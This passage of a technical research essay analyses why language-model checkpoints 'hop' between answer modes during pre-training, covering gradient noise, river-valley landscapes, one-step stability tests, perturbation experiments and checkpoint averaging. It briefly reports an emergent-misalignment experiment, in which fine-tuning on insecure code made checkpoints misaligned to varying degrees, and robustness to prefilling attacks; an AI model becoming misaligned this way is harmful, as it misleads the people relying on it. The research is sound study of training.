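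The table assumes equally strong noise in every direction, which is doubtful. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya et al., 2026) starts from the empirical observation that the variance of the noise is roughly proportional to the curvature. If it were exactly proportional, c would cancel and the weights would eventually spread about equally far in all gentle directions. The paper adds a small noise term that remains even at zero curvature, and predicts that the weights never settle in nearly flat directions, where their variance grows in proportion to the number of steps. Its experiments on vision and language models showed a clear split between directions in which the weights stayed confined and directions in which they kept spreading. It is therefore uncertain how far the weights move in gentle directions, but they certainly move slowly.

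Adam complicates the formulas but doesn't change the pattern much. In *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) solved a simplified version of Adam in which every update is +η or −η. In gentle directions, the added loss is still proportional to the learning rate and independent of the curvature. The characteristic time scales as σ/(ηc) instead of 1/(ηc), so noisier directions relax more slowly.

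### The river valley

A landscape with both steep and gentle directions resembles a valley with a river at the bottom. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, proposed this picture for language models. (The first author is Kaiyue Wen, not the Jiaxin Wen of the mode-hopping study.) They define the river as a path on which the gradient points along the direction of least curvature. The simplest example has one steep direction x and one river direction y:

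L(x, y) = ½cx² − y.

Noise keeps x bouncing between the two sides, while y advances by η at every step. The total loss is the height of the river plus the extra height from bouncing. Wen, Li and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the extra height is proportional to the current learning rate, and the distance travelled down the river is proportional to the sum of the learning rates so far. A high learning rate therefore speeds up progress down the river, but the extra height from bouncing hides some of that progress in the total loss.

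Some developers keep the learning rate constant for most of a run and then lower it quickly. The loss falls slowly during the constant phase and sharply once the decay begins. On the river-valley account, the loss drops sharply because the decay stops the bouncing and reveals progress that the model had already made.

To test this, Wen, Li and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model at a constant learning rate and computed the loss along the straight line between the checkpoints at 20B and 25B tokens. The loss was lower in the middle than at either end, as expected if the line crossed a valley. When they instead lowered the learning rate from 20B tokens onwards, the loss fell smoothly along the line from the 20B checkpoint to the new endpoint.

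Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, found both shapes again in a language model with 160 million parameters and in a small image classifier, so the pattern also occurs outside language. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) has plots that show a valley at the start of the decay and only a basin at the end. Liu and colleagues varied the final learning rate in a GPT-2 model and found that, over most of the range, the final loss was 3.145 nats plus 110 times that rate. At their peak rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴, bouncing would account for about 0.07 nats of the loss. They estimated from the slope that about 4% of the directions in weight space are steep.

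None of this evidence shows how quickly the weights cross the valley. The dip in loss between two checkpoints would also appear if the weights had drifted slowly to different sides of many gentle directions, because gentle and steep directions add about the same loss. The decay experiments provide a little more evidence about speed, since lowering the learning rate can remove the added loss only in directions that relax before the decay ends. In Liu and colleagues' runs, the decay lasted 1,000 steps, and the loss was lowest at a final learning rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Lower final rates gave higher loss, which they attribute to the rate falling too fast for the weights to adjust.

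The loss curve also has an explanation that doesn't assume a river. Belloni and colleagues report that Schaipp and co-workers noticed that a general bound from convex optimization has almost the same shape. Belloni and colleagues checked a weak form of convexity along their own training paths and found that it nearly always held. The two explanations are compatible, since the simple valley above is itself convex, but the sharp drop in loss is weaker evidence for a river than it first appears.

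Wen, Li and colleagues suggest that the steep directions in this landscape come from uncertain tokens and the gentle ones from predictable tokens. In their toy language, each city has its own distribution of residents' names, and the total curvature for a city is 1 − Σp², where p is the probability of each name. A city where 99% of residents are called Ken and the rest share one other name has a curvature of 0.02. With ten equally common names, the curvature is 0.9, or 45 times as high. The toy language is very simple, but if the result carries over to real models, skills with a single right answer, such as subtraction, may depend largely on gentle directions. Slow movement along those directions would then be more relevant to mode-hopping than fast bouncing along the steep ones.

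### Three timescales

Putting these models together gives three kinds of movement, with different predictions for the tests that one might run on a checkpoint.

| Movement | Timescale | One extra step | Averaging checkpoints | A lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation across steep directions | A few steps | Can carry the weights right across the valley | Cancels most of it | Shrinks it within tens of steps |
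| Wandering across gentle directions | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands of steps | Adds a small random displacement | Cancels much of it only if the checkpoints are further apart than the relaxation time | Slows it at once, but narrows its range only gradually |
| Drift along the valley floor | The whole run | Adds a tiny displacement in a steady direction | Gives a point partway along the path | Slows it |

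If oscillation caused mode-hopping, the model would have to give different answers on the two sides of a steep valley in the loss. A checkpoint would record whichever side the model was on, and one more step could change the answer. The smooth training loss is only weak evidence against this, because a steady oscillation adds a roughly constant amount to the loss. Lowering the learning rate should quickly reduce mode-hopping, but the effect may be temporary because the curvature can rise until training is back at the edge of stability.

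If the weights are wandering, a single step should have a much smaller effect. Random displacements accumulate with the square root of their number, so if the relaxation time is long, the 2,384 or so steps between two checkpoints in the central example move the weights about √2,384, or 49, times as far as one step does. Suppose the collapse shifted the mean margin by about 5 nats, as roughly estimated earlier, and the margin changes in proportion to how far the weights move. A typical step would then shift it by only about 0.1 nats. With a relaxation time of 240 steps, older displacements fade and the ratio drops to about 15, so a typical step would shift the margin by about 0.3 nats.

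Slow wandering can also reverse, either by chance or because the curvature pulls the weights back. It is consistent with the low correlations between datasets, since the margins on different datasets may depend on different gentle directions. Halving the learning rate would double the relaxation time and eventually reduce the typical displacement by a factor of √2, or about 30%. The quadratic model cannot show whether any gentle direction changes the subtraction margin by several nats without changing ordinary test scores, which would have to be measured on the real network.

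Drift has the smallest effect per step, but its displacements all point the same way, so 0.002 nats per step is enough to produce a shift of 5 nats over 2,384 steps. Drift along a straight river does not readily explain a collapse followed by a recovery, though. The river would have to bend, or the margin would have to fall and rise again along it, within a few thousand steps. Wen, Li and colleagues' theorems on noisy training do not address this possibility, because they assume a straight river with no noise along it. Momentum would not speed up such a reversal by itself. According to *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026), momentum speeds up travel along a very flat, slowly turning river mainly by allowing a higher learning rate.

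Standard optimization dynamics include oscillation, wandering and drift. Wen and colleagues set out to show that a single step leaves the answers unchanged. That result would be strong evidence against oscillation but much weaker evidence against wandering or drift, which can move the weights a long way between two checkpoints even though each step has little effect.

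## What local stability means and what the one-step test excludes

To test whether standard optimization dynamics could cause mode-hopping, Wen and colleagues trained an intermediate checkpoint of OLMo3-32B for one extra step. They loaded the checkpoint with its Adam state, trained it on random documents from OLMo3's pre-training data, and compared its answer probabilities on the test suite before and after the step. In May, they described a step on one document at a range of learning rates, and in September they also varied the batch size. They report that the change was negligible even with a small batch and a learning rate of 10⁻², and they call the model's behaviour locally stable.

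Loading the Adam state matters because Adam would otherwise start with averages of zero, and its bias correction would move almost every weight by the full learning rate η on the first step. With the saved averages, the extra step resembles the one the real run would have taken next.

### What "stable" can mean

In dynamical systems, a state is usually called stable if a system pushed slightly away from it stays close or comes back. The one-step test does not check for this. For example, if the loss has zero curvature in some direction, one training step barely moves the weights along that direction, but nothing pulls them back, so they can drift any distance over many steps.

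Local stability is therefore weaker than several other properties that the word might suggest:

| Property | How to test it | Does OLMo3-32B have it on the "answer+1" test? |
|---|---|---|
| Local stability | Take one training step and compare the answers before and after | Yes, according to Wen and colleagues |
| Return after a disturbance | Disturb one of two identical copies, train both on the same data and see whether the difference fades | Unknown |
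| Persistence | Keep training and see how long the mode lasts | Not reliably, even for 2,400 steps |
| Robustness to random weight changes | Add random noise to the weights, without training, and compare the answers | Unknown |

Mode-hopping shows that local stability does not persist, since one training step leaves the answers unchanged but a few thousand can reverse them. What the one-step test can exclude depends on how the change accumulates over those steps.

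### How much one step should do

If the collapse built up steadily, each of the 2,384 steps would lower accuracy by 81/2,384, or 0.034 percentage points, which is too small to notice.

Gradient noise gives a larger figure. In the one-weight model, one step adds a random displacement of typical size ησ, and the typical displacement over a long run is √V, the square root of the variance derived earlier. The ratio between them is

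ησ/√V = √(ηc(2 − ηc)).

For a relaxation time of 1,000 steps, ηc is 0.001 and one step moves the weight by 4.5% of its typical fluctuation.

Adam's momentum makes a single step smaller still. At the common setting β₁ = 0.9, a new gradient gets a weight of only 0.1 in the running average, and most of its effect arrives over the next ten or so steps. If the gradients are pure noise, averaging them reduces the size of a typical update by a factor of

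√((1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)) ≈ 0.23.

The weight's long-run fluctuation stays about the same because neighbouring updates share much of their noise and push in similar directions. One step therefore moves the weight by only about 1% of its typical fluctuation.

To convert this to a change in the margin, suppose again that the margin moves by about 5 nats between two checkpoints in the central example. With a relaxation time of 1,000 steps, values 2,384 steps apart typically differ by 1.35 times the typical fluctuation, so the typical fluctuation is about 3.7 nats. One step at the run's own learning rate would then shift the margin by about 0.04 nats. That changes each answer's probability by 1 percentage point if the two answers are tied and share all the probability, and by less than 0.1 points if one leads by 4 nats.

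A rare event would be even harder to catch. If a single unusual update caused the whole collapse, testing one randomly chosen step would miss it more than 99.9% of the time, and testing 1,000 random steps would have only about a one-in-three chance of including it.

At the run's own learning rate, we would expect a negligible change under steady drift, slow wandering or a rare large update, and a large change only under oscillation across a steep valley.

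### What the high learning rate adds

The test is more demanding at 10⁻², which is about 23 times the learning rate of the real run at 2.17T tokens. If the effect on the margin grows in proportion to the size of the step, the predictions for a 5-nat shift become:

| How the margin moves between checkpoints | One step at the run's own rate | One step at 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation across a steep valley | Up to 5 nats | Probably more |
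| Wandering with a relaxation time of 1,000 steps | 0.04 nats | 0.9 nats |
| Steady drift | 0.002 nats | 0.05 nats |
| One rare large update | Almost always near zero | Almost always near zero |

Wen and colleagues have strong evidence for rejecting oscillation at the edge of stability as a direct cause of mode-hopping. In a steep direction with ηc = 1.9, plain gradient descent is just inside its stability limit. At 23 times the learning rate, ηc is about 43, so a single step multiplies the displacement by about −42. Adam reduces the effect because it gives the new gradient only a tenth of the weight, but the disturbance is still large. If the model's answers depended on its position across the valley, this step should have changed them.

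The high learning rate also gives the test some power against wandering. The predicted shift of 0.9 nats would change the probability of a tied answer by about 20 percentage points. If the relaxation time is much longer than the gap between checkpoints, the predicted shift falls to about 0.5 nats, which would still change the probability by 12 or 13 points. If near-tied items don't move at a learning rate of 10⁻², ordinary gradient noise is probably not enough to explain the hop.

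That conclusion depends on which items and statistics are used. Random steps push the margin up as often as down, so their effects tend to cancel in an average over sampled documents. The variance, which Wen and colleagues also report, is more useful here. Shifts in the margin are also harder to detect when the model is confident. If the right answer is 4 nats behind, a favourable shift of 0.9 nats raises its probability only from 1.8% to about 4%. Most items may be in that position at the collapsed checkpoint.

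A small batch strengthens the disturbance less than one might think. The ordinary batch holds 1,024 sequences, so the gradient from a single sequence is about √1,024, or 32, times as noisy. But Adam divides by √v, and a very large gradient also enlarges v. If β₂, the fraction of the old v that Adam keeps, is 0.95, the new gradient can move a weight by at most

η(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) = 0.1η/√0.05 ≈ 0.45η,

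however large it is. That is only about twice the typical noise-driven update of 0.23η. Gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a set length before it reaches Adam, would limit the effect further.

The nominal learning rate is thus an imperfect measure of how strong the disturbance was, and the distance the weights moved and the loss after the step would be better ones. If a step at 10⁻² noticeably raised the loss but left the margins unchanged, that would be good evidence of local stability, but if the loss hardly changed either, the disturbance may have been weak.

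The one-step test does not exclude steady drift even at 10⁻², since the predicted effect of drift is only 0.05 nats. A longer test could distinguish drift from the other possibilities. Starting from one checkpoint, a researcher would train for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps at the run's own learning rate, with several random samples of data, and record the margin each time. A shift proportional to the number of steps would indicate drift, and one proportional to the square root of that number would indicate wandering. A rare large update would appear as a jump in only some samples.

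### Small disturbances that grow

One-step tests can also miss a disturbance that grows over later steps. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by making a tiny random change to one of two copies of a checkpoint, either to its weights or to one of its two Adam averages. Both copies were then trained on the same batches in the same order, so any later difference had to come from training amplifying the initial change.

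Their main model had 76.8 million parameters and trained for 5,000 steps on C4, a collection of web text. At step 2,000 they copied the model and changed the weights by one part in 100,000 of their overall size. After another 200 steps, the copies disagreed about the most probable next token at 35.7% of positions and gave different answers to 16.2% of multiple-choice questions. When the copies wrote continuations by always picking the most probable token, only 0.8% of the texts were identical, even though the validation loss was nearly unchanged.

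After 1,000 more steps, copies started from the step-2,000 checkpoint disagreed on about 27% of tokens, compared with 1% to 1.5% for copies started from step 4,000. In the terms of the first table, the later checkpoint came much closer to returning after a disturbance. Disturbing the Adam averages had about as much effect as disturbing the weights.

Liu, Xie and colleagues attribute the steady loss curve mainly to near-ties between the most probable tokens. The most probable token cannot change as long as every logit moves by less than half the gap between the top two logits. Where that gap is tiny, a small shift can change the most probable token but hardly affects the loss. In generated text, one changed token changes the context for every later token, so small differences compound.

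The experiment shows that a disturbance with almost no immediate effect can change many predictions within a few hundred steps, while the loss stays smooth. A model can therefore pass a one-step test and still be sensitive to small changes over the longer interval between checkpoints. Damping the optimizer's updates during the most sensitive stretches of training reduced this sensitivity. Disagreement after 200 steps fell from 35.7% to 0.83%, though the final validation loss rose by 0.11 nats.

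However, the changed predictions do not resemble a hop, which moves nearly all the answers on a test in the same direction. In one sample of 200 questions about everyday physics, 28 answers changed, but the gains and losses cancelled and accuracy stayed at 56.0%. If a model with 81% accuracy on two-way choices switched a random 35.7% of its answers, its accuracy would fall to 0.81 × 0.643 + 0.19 × 0.357, or about 59%. It could reach 0% only if the changes were coordinated. Amplification could influence when a hop happens, but it does not explain why the answers to 494 sums go wrong together.

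The small model was also much earlier in training. By step 2,000 it had processed about 3.4 tokens per parameter, compared with about 68 for OLMo3-32B at the start of the central example. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) cites a finding by Kwok and co-workers that small disturbances make runs drift apart mainly during an initial chaotic phase, and that this sensitivity fades as training proceeds. The contrast between steps 2,000 and 4,000 fits that pattern.

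Much of the contrast may come from the learning rate, which by the published schedule was about 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ at step 2,000 and 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ at step 4,000. Across ten checkpoints, the learning rate correlated at 0.984 with how far the two copies' updates had separated by the end of the test. The sensitivity score that the researchers designed to identify fragile checkpoints correlated at 0.640 with this separation. The score was still somewhat associated with the growth of the disturbance after they controlled for learning rate and update size, but it did not consistently outperform simpler measures in tests on other runs.

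Their experiment with OLMo-1B, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, is closer to the models in the mode-hopping study. After similar disturbances, the copies disagreed on 2.3% of tokens after both 200 and 1,000 steps, and accuracy on standard benchmarks changed by less than 0.75 percentage points. These results suggest much lower sensitivity, but the peak learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵, about a twentieth of OLMo3-32B's rate at 2.17T tokens. Learning rates for models of different sizes are not directly comparable, so it remains uncertain how OLMo3-32B would behave.

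Training on different data had a larger effect than any tiny disturbance. In a version of the OLMo-1B run that mixed two optimizers, Liu, Xie and colleagues gave the two copies different batches from step 1,000 onwards. After 200 steps the copies disagreed on 8.7% of tokens, compared with at most 1.9% when only the starting state differed. In real pre-training, fresh batches disturb the model at every step, so sensitivity to one small change explains only part of the change between checkpoints.

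### Random changes to the weights

Robustness to a training step is a separate property from robustness to random changes in the weights. A model's answers might stay the same after one training step but change after a random displacement of the same length, or the reverse. This is possible because training steps follow gradients, which may not point in the directions that matter for a particular test.

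Large models seem to have many versions nearby in weight space that behave differently. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of pre-trained models and looked for versions that did better on particular tasks. Such versions were common enough around large, well-trained models to find by random sampling, but so rare around small or poorly trained ones that finding them required a method like gradient descent. If the same holds for the shallow and general modes, a large model may need only a small change to its weights to switch between them. This would fit the finding that large models hop between modes on tests where small ones stay in the shallow mode.

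The specialists need not contain different circuits, though. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) reports an experiment that added a fixed random bias to the model's logits before it chose each token, without changing the weights. This matched, and sometimes exceeded, the gains from changing the weights. To a first approximation, small changes to the weights matter through the logit shifts they cause. The experiment shows that better scores on a task are poor evidence of useful structure in the surrounding weights, but it does not rule that structure out.

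The same caution applies to the "answer+1" test, where the shallow answer is always 33. If 33 is a single token, a bias of several nats in its favour would lower the margin on all 494 sums at once, without any change in the parts of the network that subtract. The bias could appear only in prompts of this kind, since a general preference for 33 would also affect ordinary text. Comparing the logit of 33 on the same sums with and without the counting pattern would help to identify it. A fixed bias explains the flipped-answer test less easily, because the shallow answer in that test is "positive" for some reviews and "negative" for others.

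Researchers usually measure robustness by the loss. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports how much random change 72 checkpoints of language models with 30 to 600 million parameters could tolerate before their loss on held-out text rose by 0.05 or 0.1 nats. Checkpoints tolerated larger changes when their correct predictions had larger margins relative to a measure of spread (rank correlation 0.83). Such a threshold is of little use for detecting mode-hopping, because the answers on a narrow test could reverse long before the loss rises by 0.05 nats.

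A more relevant experiment would move the OLMo3-32B checkpoint at 2.17T tokens in random directions, by the same distance that separates it from the checkpoint at 2.19T. Each layer would move as far as it did in the real run. If the score usually stayed near 81%, the direction in which training moved the weights would matter. If it often collapsed, the general mode would be so fragile that almost any displacement of that length could end it.

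### Whether the difference survives fine-tuning

In several experiments by Wen and colleagues, differences between neighbouring checkpoints persisted after fine-tuning, which trains a checkpoint for many steps on new material. If the checkpoints differed only in some superficial preference, one might expect fine-tuning to erase the difference.

Two of these tested out-of-context reasoning, which means working out a fact that the training examples imply but never state. In one, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint on the inputs and outputs of a Python function with a meaningless name, then asked the model what the function does. In the other, they gave distances and directions from an unnamed city, such as that it is 1,800 km from Beijing, and asked for the city's name. The results changed abruptly from checkpoint to checkpoint. They suspect that the internal representations needed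 for these inferences break and recover during pre-training.

In the emergent-misalignment experiment, the effect of fine-tuning on insecure code changed sign repeatedly over the pre-training run. Noise alone can change the sign of a small effect, so comparing the size of the swings between checkpoints with the spread across fine-tuning runs from the same checkpoint is a better way to measure how much the checkpoint matters.

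Training can amplify a small initial difference, as the experiments with paired copies show, so different results after fine-tuning do not prove that a mode persisted. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found another example in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They split one partly trained model into six branches that differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pre-training data, or 0.1% to 1% of the preceding data. After identical instruction tuning, the branches scored within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusals and general ability, but they differed widely after identical further training by either preference optimization or reinforcement learning.

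The 20B tokens between neighbouring OLMo3-32B checkpoints in the central example are also about 0.9% of the preceding data. The comparison makes it plausible that a short stretch of pre-training can have delayed effects. However, all the OLMo3 windows are random samples of one mixture, so they should differ less than windows that researchers deliberately make different.

Wen and colleagues also compared the checkpoints at 4.5T and 4.9T tokens after full post-training. For mathematics, they trained both for several passes over worked reasoning. They had also tried reinforcement learning, but reported in May that the model's reasoning quickly became too short. For general post-training, they combined 49,000 ordinary examples from OLMo3's dataset with 1,000 safety examples.

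The earlier checkpoint scored 6.5 points higher on GPQA, the science test. The standard error of that difference is about 3 points for GPQA's main set of 448 questions and about 5 points for its hardest subset of 198. Fine-tuning also adds variation. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, across 75 fine-tuning runs, the median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 points. The GPQA result is therefore suggestive at best. The 32-point gap in robustness to prefilling attacks is much harder to attribute to such variation.

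The 4.5T checkpoint's better results might still come from something other than its mode. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* shows that models in flatter regions of the loss landscape retain more of their abilities through later training. A short extra training phase that favours flatness reduced forgetting by 31% in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. High learning rates also favour flat regions, and OLMo3-32B's learning rate fell by about a quarter between 4.5T and 4.9T tokens, so the later checkpoint may be in a sharper region. But such a gradual change should make the results decline steadily with further pre-training. When Wen and colleagues sampled more checkpoints around these two, the one at 4.5T remained the best, which is more consistent with something particular to that checkpoint.

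More ordinary measures may not reveal such differences. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) describes fine-tuning intermediate checkpoints of a base model for conversation. Late checkpoints won nearly 50% of comparisons with the fine-tuned final checkpoint, so they were about as good at chat. But longer pre-training made the models' behaviour depend more on the choice of fine-tuning data.

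GPQA and prefilling attacks measure how a checkpoint behaves after more training, not whether it still prefers subtraction over counting. A direct test would run the original suite on both checkpoints before and after each kind of post-training, with several fine-tuning runs per checkpoint. If the margins still separated the two checkpoints afterwards, the difference would have persisted through thousands of updates on unrelated material. It would then be hard to explain why a similar number of ordinary pre-training steps can reverse it.

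## What checkpoint averaging removes and why some hopping remains

One training step reveals little about movement that builds up over thousands of steps, so Wen and colleagues also tried checkpoint averaging. They averaged the weights of five consecutive OLMo3-32B checkpoints at a time and ran the successive-answer tests on the resulting models. If random displacements around a common centre cause the hopping, an averaged model should lie nearer the centre and hop less. The averaged models did hop less, but they still hopped. Whether the remaining hopping is evidence against noise as the cause depends on how much hopping noise should leave after five checkpoints are averaged.

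### Why averaging reduces noise

*MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a method for steadier evaluation during pre-training, gives the simplest account of checkpoint averaging, or merging. It models each checkpoint as a common centre plus a random displacement. If the displacements are independent and each has variance V, the average of N of them has variance V/N, so the typical displacement shrinks by a factor of √N. With five checkpoints, about 45% of it remains.

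Checkpoints from one run share a history, however, and shared displacements do not cancel. If ρ is the average correlation between pairs of checkpoints, the variance becomes

(V/N) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

At ρ = 1, averaging achieves nothing. Wang and colleagues argue that checkpoints billions of tokens apart are almost independent, because correlations fade exponentially along a training run. How quickly they fade depends on the direction in weight space. In the one-weight model with gradient noise, the correlation between two checkpoints k steps apart is (1 − ηc)ᵏ, so it depends on the relaxation time. For five checkpoints with the 2,384-step spacing of the central example, the model gives:

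| Relaxation time (steps) | Correlation between neighbours | Displacement left after averaging five |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Almost 0 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 0.79 | 84% |
| 100,000 | 0.98 | 98% |

Averaging therefore works poorly in very gentle directions, but those directions also change little from one checkpoint to the next. With a relaxation time of 100,000 steps, neighbouring checkpoints typically differ by only a fifth of the long-run fluctuation, so movement in such a direction is unlikely to cause a collapse and recovery within 40B tokens.

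A moving average can also look steadier than it is. If each merge drops the oldest of five checkpoints and adds a new one, the change from one merge to the next is a fifth of the difference between those two checkpoints. If the noise is independent across checkpoints, jumps between neighbouring points on the curve shrink by a factor of five, but the overall spread shrinks only by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

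Averaging does not remove drift. If the centre moves steadily, the average sits near the middle of the window. With five checkpoints 20B tokens apart, it lags the newest one by 40B tokens, or about 4,800 steps.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extra-Merge*, worked out both effects for a river valley. They proved that averaging N checkpoints reduces the expected squared distance from the valley floor to at most

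(1/N) · [1 + 2ε/(1 − ε)]

times the value for one checkpoint. Here ε is the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints in the slowest of the directions across the valley. For five checkpoints and ε = 0.09, the bound is 0.24. For ε = 0.79 it is about 1.7, which guarantees no improvement at all.

Zhou and colleagues also looked for the remaining drift in GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 124 million to 2 billion parameters. They averaged eight checkpoints at a time, 500 steps apart. A single direction accounted for more than 94% of the variance among five successive averages. Some of this concentration comes from the overlap between averaging windows, which turns independent noise into a random walk. In a space with very many dimensions, five points on a random walk have about 65% of their variance along one direction. The measured share is much higher, which is good evidence that the averages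 were drifting.

### Averaging weights and averaging scores

If a score changes linearly with the weights, the merged model's score equals the average of the individual scores. If the score f has curvature, described by its matrix of second derivatives H, and is quadratic over the region in question, then

f(average weights) = average of f(θᵢ) − ½ · average of dᵢᵀHdᵢ,

where θᵢ are the weights of checkpoint i and dᵢ is its displacement from the average.

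For the loss, H is strongly positive across the valley, so a merged model has a lower loss than the checkpoints it combines have on average. Wang and colleagues found that merged models also scored higher on benchmarks than the average of the checkpoints in their window, and sometimes higher than the best of them.

There is no similar reason to expect a bonus on the margin, because training pushes the loss towards a minimum without pushing the margin on the "answer+1" test towards a maximum. As a first guess, then, the merged model's margin is the average of the five margins. If so, merging helps when that average is positive and hurts when it is negative.

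### Averaging as a stand-in for learning-rate decay

Developers usually quieten the noise by lowering the learning rate. In *WSM*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed with a short piece of algebra that averaging does something similar. Each checkpoint is the previous one plus the updates made in between, so an early update is present in every later checkpoint, while a late update is present in only a few. If checkpoint j has weight cⱼ in the average, the updates in interval i count with weight

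wᵢ = cᵢ + cᵢ₊₁ + … + cₖ,

where checkpoint k is the last. For a plain mean of five checkpoints, every update before the first checkpoint counts in full. Updates in the next four intervals count for 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. The merged model is what training would have produced if the learning rate had shrunk those same updates in equal stages, so a plain mean imitates linear decay. Other sets of weights imitate other decay curves.

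Checkpoint averaging imitates learning-rate decay imperfectly because the smaller steps of a real decay would lead to different weights, where the gradients are different. Tian and colleagues also ignore the optimizer's state in their derivation.

They tested the idea on Ling-mini, a model with 16.3 billion parameters that uses 1.4 billion of them for each token. They trained it at a constant learning rate. At 2T, 4T, 6T, 8T and 10T tokens, they compared decaying the learning rate over 100B tokens with averaging four checkpoints from the preceding 100B tokens, which needed no further training. The two methods gave similar benchmark scores throughout. Averaging checkpoints from within a decay gave no further gain, and neither did decaying from an averaged model, which suggests that the two methods remove much the same thing.

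Ling-mini's training conditions were close to those in the central example of mode-hopping. Its batches of 2,048 sequences of 4,096 tokens contained exactly as many tokens as OLMo3-32B's, and its learning rate of 4.78 × 10⁻⁴ was within about 10% of OLMo3-32B's at 2.17T tokens. The architectures differ, but merging five OLMo3-32B checkpoints spanning 80B tokens should give much of the benefit of learning-rate decay on ordinary benchmarks.

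Tian and colleagues also varied the number of checkpoints within an 80B-token window:

| Checkpoints averaged | Spacing | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 60.33 |
| 2 | 40B tokens | 62.77 |
| 4 | 20B tokens | 63.36 |
| 8 | 10B tokens | 63.78 |
| 16 | 5B tokens | 63.63 |

Most of the gain came from the first few checkpoints. The length of the window mattered more than the spacing of checkpoints within it, although longer windows also brought diminishing returns.

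Merging and decay are not fully interchangeable. In a comparison that switched to high-quality data for the last 400B tokens, the merged model had a better average score than the decayed one (63.95 against 62.67) but a higher loss (0.697 against 0.675). A merge is therefore a low-compute estimate of what a decay would do, but nobody has yet checked that estimate on a test that shows mode-hopping.

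Some developers now use much longer windows. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a technical report on an NVIDIA model, describes monitoring pre-training with merges of checkpoints taken every 25B tokens over a 500B-token window. At the end of pre-training, the developers compared windows from 125B to 1T tokens and chose a 500B window for its balance of knowledge, mathematics and code.

### How much averaging steadies ordinary benchmarks

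The fullest measurements come from Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*. They tracked seven models, from 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on about 2.1T tokens of Japanese, English and code. After the early steps, they had a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Scores rose over the long run but fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next in all of the nine task categories except translation.

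To measure this, they used the mean total variation, the average absolute change in score between consecutive checkpoints:

MTV = [1/(K − 1)] · Σ |Lᵢ₊₁ − Lᵢ|,

where Lᵢ is the score of checkpoint i and K is the number of checkpoints. A second measure, the instability score, compares the outputs themselves, so it also registers a change from one wrong answer to another. Neither measure fell consistently with model size over the last 20% of training.

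Averaging between 2 and 20 checkpoints reduced both measures, and wider windows reduced them more. Nishida and colleagues argue that if the merged model's score is roughly the average of the individual scores, the change between successive merges is an average of the individual changes, so it cannot be larger than their average size. This rules out an increase in the MTV but does not determine how large the reduction will be.

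In the 13B model, averaging reduced the spread modestly. It raised the overall score from 47.7% to about 48.3% and lowered the score's standard deviation across late checkpoints from 0.6 to 0.4 percentage points. On multiple-choice questions, the standard deviation fell from 2.9 points to between 2.3 and 2.5 at several window sizes. If the fluctuations had been independent, averaging only two checkpoints would have lowered it to 2.1 points. Some of the remaining spread may be steady improvement, which averaging does not remove, and some may be correlated noise. On benchmarks where nobody has proposed competing circuits, averaging also normally removes only part of the spread.

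Wang and colleagues instead measured the rank correlation between a checkpoint's place in the run and its score. A value of 1 means every later checkpoint scores higher, and a value near 0 means the order looks random. In a model with 8.6 billion parameters, averaging four checkpoints 12.5B tokens apart raised the correlation on RACE, a reading test, from 0.24 to 0.75. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it fell from 0.25 to 0.20. Averaging more checkpoints had uneven effects; on a set of Chinese mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.70 with four checkpoints and 0.25 with twelve. The correlation depends on how large the fluctuations are relative to the underlying trend, so a low value can also mean that a model has nearly stopped improving.

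Checkpoint averaging helps less late in training. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, plain averaging lowered the loss while the learning rate was high, but helped less as the rate decayed. Averaging ten checkpoints from near the end of Pythia-12B's training raised the mean score on four benchmarks only from 56.88% to 57.07%, and one score fell.

### Why the benchmarks are smooth in one study and unsteady in another

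These fluctuations seem to contradict Wen and colleagues, who used the smooth rise of ordinary benchmark scores as their main control against noise. Part of the difference probably comes from scoring. Nishida and colleagues had the models write out their answers. In four of the nine categories, including multiple-choice questions, they scored by exact match, so an answer in the wrong format counts as a mistake. Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities of fixed answers, which removes that source of variation.

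Scale may matter even more. If scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, neighbouring checkpoints differ by about 3.3 points on average, while the two changes in the central example of mode-hopping average 81 points. A curve that wobbles by 3 points looks smooth on an axis from 0 to 100, especially beside one that falls from 81% to 0%. The central example is an extreme case, so a fair comparison would report the MTV of every test in the suite alongside that of the ten ordinary datasets.

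Changes in single answers can also cancel out in a total. Nishida and colleagues found many questions on which the 13B model alternated between right and wrong until late in training, while the category scores moved much less. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* describes the same pattern in the loss, which falls smoothly over a whole body of text but rises and falls suddenly on individual examples. Mode-hopping is unusual because nearly all the answers on a test change together.

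Smooth benchmark scores are weak evidence that the weights have stopped fluctuating, since Nishida and colleagues found fluctuations of a few points in models of every size they examined.

### The merge of five checkpoints

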